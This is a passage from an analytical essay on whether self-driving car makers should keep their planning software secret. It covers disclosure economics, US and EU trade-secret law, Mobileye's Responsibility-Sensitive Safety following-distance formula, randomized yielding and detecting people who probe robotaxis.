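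A simple example with made-up numbers shows how secrecy can backfire. Suppose a flaw in a planner is worth $5,000 to an honest researcher and $100,000 to an equally skilled criminal, and examining the planner costs $20,000 if its code is secret. The researcher doesn't look, because the work would cost more than the flaw is worth to them. The criminal does, and finds the flaw first. If the code is public and examining it costs nothing, both look, and the researcher finds the flaw first half the time.

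Park and Park prove that, in a stable outcome with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in any closed system than in any open one. They show that the number of hackers need not be very large. If the expected number examining a system is five, the chance that nobody examines it is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

That condition may not hold for a self-driving car. If the expected number is 0.5, the chance that nobody looks is about 61%, and secrecy may leave the flaw undiscovered. In the example above, a prankster who valued the flaw at $10,000 would also stay away. The model also assumes that examining a given system costs everyone the same, but a company's own engineers can search their planner for far less than any outsider. The model supports openness most strongly when many capable attackers are interested and the company's own testing is poor. AI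 tools could increase the number of attackers, because they have made it possible for many more people to search for software flaws, as Park and Park point out.

Wan and colleagues could explain the flaws they found in two self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, because the code for both is public. Anyone reading Apollo's code can see, for example, that its sideways margin from stationary obstacles is 0.4 metres. Someone without the code would need a long series of staged tests to estimate that number. The same researchers did not have Waymo's code, so they could not confirm why one of its cars had stalled beside cones.

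Publishing a fault also has drawbacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully public software flaws with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread further. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same, according to the researchers' summary for LSE. They suggest that publicity also speeds up countermeasures. Once a robotaxi operator has a fix, it can install it without waiting for millions of customers to act, which should shorten the dangerous period.

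### Trade secrets and the right to watch

Trade-secret law protects a planner's code much better than its behaviour. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that has value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act forbids acquiring the information by theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy, but it expressly doesn't count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper means.

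Timing how long a robotaxi waits behind a delivery lorry therefore seems to be legal under that law. The waiting time might not qualify as a trade secret, since anyone with a stopwatch could measure it. The law treats stolen files differently. After Waymo accused a former engineer of taking thousands of confidential files before joining Uber, Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

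Watching from a public place isn't always lawful, however. In 1970 a US appeals court ruled against two photographers who had flown over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. The unfinished plant had no roof, and the court thought it unreasonable to expect the company to build one just to hide the plant from view. A robotaxi company would struggle to make the same argument, because it chooses to run its cars in public view every day.

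The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, more explicitly allows people to acquire a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product available to the public. They may also test a product lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid legal duty not to. A rider or owner may have such a duty because they accepted terms that forbid reverse engineering, whereas a bystander has accepted no terms. It is less clear whether a robotaxi that nobody can buy counts as a product available to the public.

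An outsider who obstructs traffic to test a self-driving car could break traffic law even if trade-secret law allows them to learn about its planner this way. Trade-secret law does little to stop attackers who learn by watching, so a company has to protect its cars in other ways.

### Driving that stays safe when others know the rules

The most direct protection is a planner whose safety doesn't depend on surprise. In 2017 the Israeli company Mobileye published a set of rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them sets the minimum distance *d* behind another car:

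*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_L²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *v*_L is the speed of the car in front. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the car behind accelerates at *a* during its reaction time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres.

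A driver in front who knows this formula still can't cause a collision by braking suddenly, as long as the assumptions hold, but can use it to delay the car. If someone cuts in with a gap of 10 metres, the car has to drop back another 16 metres, which takes 16 seconds at a speed difference of 1 metre per second. Another driver may then cut into the larger gap. No rule can prevent every collision, because an oncoming driver can swerve into the car too late for any response to help.

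Retraining on dangerous situations also works without secrecy, and roughly halved the collision rates of the two planners that Seyam and colleagues tested. But an attacker can search again afterwards, so the maker has to keep retraining. Retraining is also a poor remedy for excessive caution, since a planner that learned to ignore roadside objects might hit one.

### Unpredictable responses

Swire suggests that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones at random, so that every attack is like the first. The equivalent for a car would be to vary its responses. Suppose a driver who cuts in saves 5 seconds if the car makes room and loses 20 if it doesn't. If the car makes room with probability *p*, cutting in stops being worthwhile when

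5*p* < 20(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is below 0.8. The car would have to refuse slightly more than one attempt in five. An outsider could estimate *p* to within about 8 percentage points from 100 attempts, but knowing it would not tell them what the car would do next.

Unpredictable refusals to let drivers merge would mostly affect people who aren't trying to exploit the car. If 95% of merging drivers simply need to change lane, they would face 95% of the refusals. Unpredictability can also be dangerous, because other drivers plan around what they expect a car to do.

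A more basic limit is that random responses are suitable only where either choice is safe, which rules out the most exploitable responses. The car can refuse another driver only by declining to make room early. If that driver pushes in anyway, the car still has to brake, and a determined driver can rely on that. Nor would anyone want a car to choose at random whether to stop for a pedestrian.

### Catching people who probe

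A company can also look for people who test its cars repeatedly. Suppose its software flags half of all staged encounters and one ordinary encounter in a thousand. Someone who staged 60 probes using the same car would get about 30 flags. An innocent driver who met the company's cars 100 times would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting three or more. A threshold of three flags would catch most careless investigators.

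Even so, in a region where a million drivers each had 100 such encounters, about 155 innocent people would reach the threshold. Some of them might drive the same difficult route every day. The company would also have to keep records of everyone's number plates, which many people would reasonably object to. Several drivers could avoid detection by dividing the probes among themselves.

A company has good reason to keep the detection rules secret. Swire distinguishes a hidden pit from a hidden camera, because a trespasser who falls into the pit learns where it is, while one who passes the camera may learn nothing. Similarly, someone probing the car sees at once whether it made room, but may never find out that it also sent a report.

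### Legal deterrence

The threat of punishment doesn't depend on keeping the planner secret either. It should work best against people who are easy to identify and whose intention is obvious, such as someone who repeatedly puts cones in front of robotaxis. A driver who cuts in can say that they needed the lane, and in any single case that may well be true. Local courts may be unable to punish foreign agents.

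The same threat can discourage people from reporting faults. Park and Park count a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, along with documentation and rewards for reporting flaws, as part of what makes a system open. A robotaxi company could make that promise for tests on a closed track or in a simulator while keeping its weights secret. It would still have to decide how much of the planner to let researchers run, because without access to the software they would have the same difficulty as anyone watching the cars on the street.
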